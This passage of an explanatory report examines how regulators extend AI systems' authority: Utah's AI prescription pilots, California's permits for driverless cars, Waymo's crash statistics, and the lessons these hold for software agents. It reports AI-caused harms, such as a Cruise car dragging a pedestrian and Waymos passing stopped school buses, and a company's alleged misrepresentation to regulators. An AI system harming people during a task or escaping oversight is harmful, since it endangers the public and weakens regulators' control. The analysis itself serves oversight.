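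Jaiswal and colleagues raised a more specific objection in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found no evidence in public documents that Doctronic's AI can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. The AI asks patients about recent tests, but a patient may misremember a result or not know that a test is overdue. Levothyroxine, which treats an underactive thyroid, is on the list and requires blood tests for safe use. More cases of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, but it might help to give the AI the test results or to escalate every patient whose results it can't obtain.

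They also found it unclear who would be held responsible for a mistake. Doctronic's terms of service deny that it creates a physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but Doctronic's terms could make those remedies hard to use. The agreement also excuses Doctronic from the usual duty to keep and provide a patient's medical record.

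The agreement also protects physicians. The Division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal the AI handled, provided the physician doesn't deal directly with the patient or another clinician. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's assurance that licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". A physician's name on a prescription protects patients less if the physician faces little risk for leaving the decision to the AI.

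Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, also criticised the unclear liability in a March commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports that she is concerned about "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. This concern applies to Doctronic, which has promised updates. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants states to develop a licensing framework for AI instead. A licence would make responsibilities clearer, but the state would still have to decide how much evidence to require before granting one.

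### The current phase and the newer pilots

Doctronic was still in the first phase in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The original term of its agreement with the state ended on 24 October. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that any continuation would require a new decision and that the law allows at most two 12-month extensions. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available, which suggests but doesn't confirm that the state extended the agreement.

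Utah has also extended AI prescribing beyond renewals. On 5 October, Nolla Health began offering first prescriptions for mild and moderate acne to adults in the state. A patient scans their face with a phone and answers health questions, and the AI chooses among eight creams and other skin treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued and for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards. They then check at least 10% each month.

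The state also approved August AI to renew medicines for long-term conditions and Expect Fitness to provide pelvic floor therapy. Both companies need written permission before reducing human oversight. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Utah's expanded programme includes two large health systems and outside evaluators.

The new rules address several of the earlier criticisms. Nolla met with the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. For pilots of this kind, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two independent physicians to approve each early prescription. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and it automatically returns the system to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement has no automatic return to full review.

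The agreement threshold is lower, at 95%. Nolla could meet it with five disagreements in its first 100 cases, which would leave an upper bound of about 10% on the true disagreement rate. A rate that high may be acceptable for creams whose usual side effects are redness and dryness, but it would be hard to defend for blood thinners.

The state also requires the AI to catch every "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out automated treatment. This is a better safeguard than another agreement rate because it isolates the errors most likely to do harm. But the pilot tests this only when a patient has such a condition. If ten of the first 100 patients have one and the AI catches all ten, it could still be missing as many as a quarter of such patients. The state could get far more evidence, without putting anyone at risk, by testing the AI on several hundred invented patients who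 each have a hard stop.

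## Driverless cars

Utah limits its prescription AI with a list of medicines, while regulators limit driverless cars mainly by place and driving conditions. One company has now driven far enough within such limits to provide evidence that no pilot could. Much of the experience comes from California, which rewrote its rules in April 2026.

### The operational design domain

A car's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its manufacturer has designed it to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and hours. For example, a robotaxi's domain might include the streets of central San Francisco at up to 35 miles an hour, day and night, except in thick fog. The domain limits the car's authority much as a risk class limits the refund agent's. The car may drive itself only within its domain, where it makes every driving decision.

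California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the domain. Software can easily enforce limits on streets and hours by checking a map and a clock. Limits on weather are harder to enforce, because the car has to detect through its own sensors when fog has become too thick for those sensors.

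The manufacturer also has to explain how a car that encounters such conditions reaches a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Stopping is the car's equivalent of escalation, but it can be riskier than leaving a refund request for a clerk because a car stopped in traffic may itself be a hazard.

Restricting a driverless car to a defined domain doesn't cap the harm the way the $50 limit does for the refund agent. The car can still kill someone at 25 miles an hour on a street it has driven a thousand times.

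### California's three permits

A manufacturer needs three permits in turn. The table combines the requirements for ordinary cars from Article 3.8 and the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Step | What the company may do | Main evidence it must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Test on public roads with a trained person in the driver's seat | Tests in controlled conditions that resemble the domain, and a safety case |
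| Testing without a driver | Test with nobody in the driver's seat, and without charging passengers | 50,000 self-driven miles with a driver on board, reports of crashes, hard braking and system failures, and a safety case |
| Deployment | Operate outside a testing programme | 50,000 more miles without a driver, similar reports, and a safety case |
| Widening the domain after deployment | Add areas, types of road, hours or conditions | 25,000 test miles, with or without a driver, and an updated safety case |

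The two testing stages require a total of at least 100,000 miles before driverless deployment, or 1 million for heavy trucks, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Teamsters union has sued the DMV over the truck rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). A separate state body, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether companies may charge for driverless rides.

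California sets the distances that the cars must cover in testing, but not the number of crashes or system failures that would rule out an application. The DMV has to be satisfied that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules don't define this term.

Fifty thousand miles is also a small sample. American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one in roughly 530,000 miles. A car that crashed 30 times as often would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. Engineers can use those miles to study faults and confirm that the car can cope with ordinary traffic in its domain, but not to show that it is as safe as a human driver.

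The safety case has to supply the rest of the argument. According to CalChamber's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), the 2018 rules required a manufacturer to certify that it had tested its cars and was satisfied that they were safe. The new rules keep that certification but also require a description of the safety case, which the DMV may discuss with outside experts. This is an improvement because experts can challenge the company's reasoning, which they could hardly do when the company only had to state that it was satisfied.

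Once the company has a deployment permit, it needs approval to add a car model, operate in a new area or change its hours. It also needs approval to raise the maximum speed more than 15 miles an hour above the approved speed. Because the increase is measured from the approved speed, the company can't get around the limit with a series of smaller increases. The allowance is still generous, since going from 35 to 50 miles an hour roughly doubles the energy of an impact.

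New software isn't on the list of changes that need approval, and the rules require manufacturers to update their software when safety requires it. Making a company wait months to fix a dangerous fault would be foolish, but the car on the road may soon differ considerably from the one that drove the test miles.

The revision also gives the DMV more ways to reduce a company's authority. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The DMV can also require a company to put drivers back in its cars. The DMV lifts a restriction once the company shows how it fixed the problem. The rules don't require the company to repeat its test miles first.

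### The calculation that seemed to rule out road testing

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure test, with each mile as a case:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

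A fleet would need to cover that distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Google had 55 cars at the time, and its fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because that figure applies only if there are no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take the hundred cars about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before release. They called for other methods of testing and for regulations that could change as evidence came in.

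Driverless cars were tested before release, but regulators let companies carry the public while evidence of the cars' safety was still accumulating. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had set out the case for early release. Cars released early might improve faster and save more lives overall, though a crash by an unready car could turn the public against all driverless cars.

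### What Waymo's mileage can settle

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven about 271 million miles with nobody behind the wheel by the end of June 2026, in five areas from Atlanta to San Francisco. Its cars were already covering over 4 million miles a week when it published its 170-million-mile update. At that pace, a fleet needs about 16 months to cover the distance that would have taken RAND's hundred cars 12.5 years.

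Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes its cars have than human drivers, both as a percentage and as a number of crashes. The approximate counts below come from these two figures. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in which any airbag opens | About 435 | About 78 | 82% (78% to 86%) |
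| Crash with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Death | About 3, at the national rate of 1.09 | At least 2 | Too few to tell |

Chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the lower rates of crashes that open an airbag or cause an injury. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer crashes causing injuries of any severity over the first 220 million miles. The evidence of a reduction in serious-injury crashes is also strong now, though it rests on about three crashes. The published reduction has risen from 92% at 170 million miles to 94% and then 95%. All three figures fit the same three crashes spread over more miles, so the rise needn't mean that the cars have become safer.

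Minor crashes happen often enough to measure, but comparing driverless cars with human drivers is hard because people often don't report damage like a dented bumper. Kalra and Paddock noted that the true human crash rate might be 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported rate. A company that records every scrape can look worse than human drivers if it compares itself with police reports, or better if it adds too many unreported crashes to the human total.

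The effect of driverless cars on deaths remains unsettled. Waymo's cars had driven about 275 million miles by the end of June, but they had been in at least two fatal crashes, both in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist died after hitting the back of a Waymo and then being struck by another vehicle.

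With two deaths in 271 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate of 1.09 in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo would need to reach a total of about 578 million miles without a third death to bring the bound down to the human rate. At 4 million miles a week, that would take until about the end of 2027.

The comparison includes both crashes, even though the Waymo doesn't seem to have caused either, because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes that involved blameless drivers. Leaving such crashes out only for Waymo would bias the comparison. The national rate is still a rough match because it covers rural roads and motorways, while most of Waymo's miles have been on city streets.

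The 271 million miles also come from many versions of the software. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to an engineers' mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's reminder that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. Waymo's record is therefore better evidence of how safe the fleet has been over several years than of how safe a ride will be tomorrow.

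### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* compares the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving across 11 types of crash. It counts crashes regardless of fault, so the results don't depend on the company's opinion of who was to blame. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

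These headline figures come without uncertainty intervals, an omission that matters most for the last one. At the human crash rate implied by Waymo's later figures, human drivers would have had about 12 serious crashes over that distance, so an 85% reduction means that Waymo had about two. With so few crashes, the result is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 40% to 98%. Data from the later mileage narrow that range considerably, but Waymo published them on its own website.

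Outsiders can check much of the comparison, which is its main strength. Waymo releases the data files, links its crashes to reports it must file with the federal government, and adjusts the human benchmark to reflect where its cars drive. Most criticism concerns what the comparison leaves out. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that the cars use only city roads the company has already mapped and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo says the benchmark is for surface streets, so it is of little use for judging safety on motorways.

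The average human driver used as the benchmark includes drunk drivers, and Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes. This average is a fair benchmark for the effect on a whole city if driverless cars replace all kinds of driving. But if a passenger would otherwise take a taxi with a sober professional driver, the benefit is probably smaller than 95%.

Waymo's cars also travel empty between rides, so fewer people are on board to be injured. This could lower the injury figures without the cars being any safer, although it should affect the airbag figures much less. None of these objections seems large enough to explain a difference of about 80% in airbag crashes. They give more reason to doubt the exact percentage, or whether it would hold on a snowy rural road.

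### Cruise

Cruise, owned by General Motors, had also driven millions of driverless miles when its programme failed. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had objected that the cars were getting in its crews' way. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

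On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It cited danger to the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because the video it was first shown ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to show officials the whole video but had failed to tell them about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

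Cruise's cars had driven more than 5 million miles without a human driver by then. That was enough to learn something about ordinary collisions, but hardly tested what a car would do with a person underneath it. When Cruise recalled the software, it estimated that without a fix a similar crash might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of such a crash in 5 million miles was only 5% to 39%.

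The second injury came from a safety measure. Pulling over is normally the right response to a crash, and California's rules still require manufacturers to explain how a failing car will move out of traffic where practicable. Cruise could have tested the manoeuvre safely with a dummy on a closed track, but only if someone had thought of that situation. Driving more miles would have been a slow and dangerous way to discover the problem.

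### Failures that appeared as fleets grew

Waymo's crash record doesn't include everything that can go wrong. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The regulator thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how many miles the cars had driven.

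The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported about 20 illegal passes by Waymos since the start of the school year, including several after the company updated its software to prevent them. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

Neither agency reported any injuries when it began investigating, so these passes would not appear in a table of crashes. They are still useful as near misses, because any one of them could have killed a child crossing at the wrong moment. A company can complete 50,000 test miles and meet very few buses unloading children, particularly if it does much of its testing outside school hours.

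A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 revealed a different weakness. Waymo's cars could cross junctions with dead traffic lights, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars blocked the streets until Waymo paused the service. A pilot with a few cars would probably not have revealed this, because it would have produced too few requests to overwhelm the staff.

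Driverless cars also blocked emergency responders and drove into crime scenes, which helped prompt California to revise its rules, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Companies must now direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. Since July 2026, police have also been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a car breaks a traffic law, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

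IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that from 2028, local authorities will be able to fine companies up to $10,000 if their cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and makes it arrive too late, the delay still won't count as a crash.

### How far this carries over to software agents

Driving is unusually well suited to extending an AI system's authority on the basis of evidence. Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure to risk, and a crash leaves damage that the car's sensors, another driver or the police will usually notice. By contrast, an AI agent that gives a customer someone else's address may leave no sign that anything went wrong. An organisation can count the agent's tasks, but one task may be a single payment and another a week of changes to a program, so the total is a poor measure of exposure.

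Decades of crash reports also provide a benchmark for human driving, though they omit many minor crashes. The shop had to create its own benchmark by auditing its clerks, and Utah still has none for ordinary renewals.

Agents have some advantages over driverless cars. A developer can replay old cases through an agent cheaply, and a widely used agent may handle more tasks in a month than Waymo's cars make trips. But Waymo controls its cars and their software, and chooses which streets they use. Companies that buy the same agent give it different tools, instructions and permissions, so one company may learn very little from another's clean record. People also have more reason to trick an agent that pays refunds than a car they are riding in.

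The lesson from Cruise carries over better than the mileage figures do. An organisation should test what its system does after something goes wrong, including the steps meant to make things safe. For example, if the shop's software automatically reverses refunds that look suspicious, the shop needs to know what happens when the software reverses an honest customer's refund or reverses the same refund twice.
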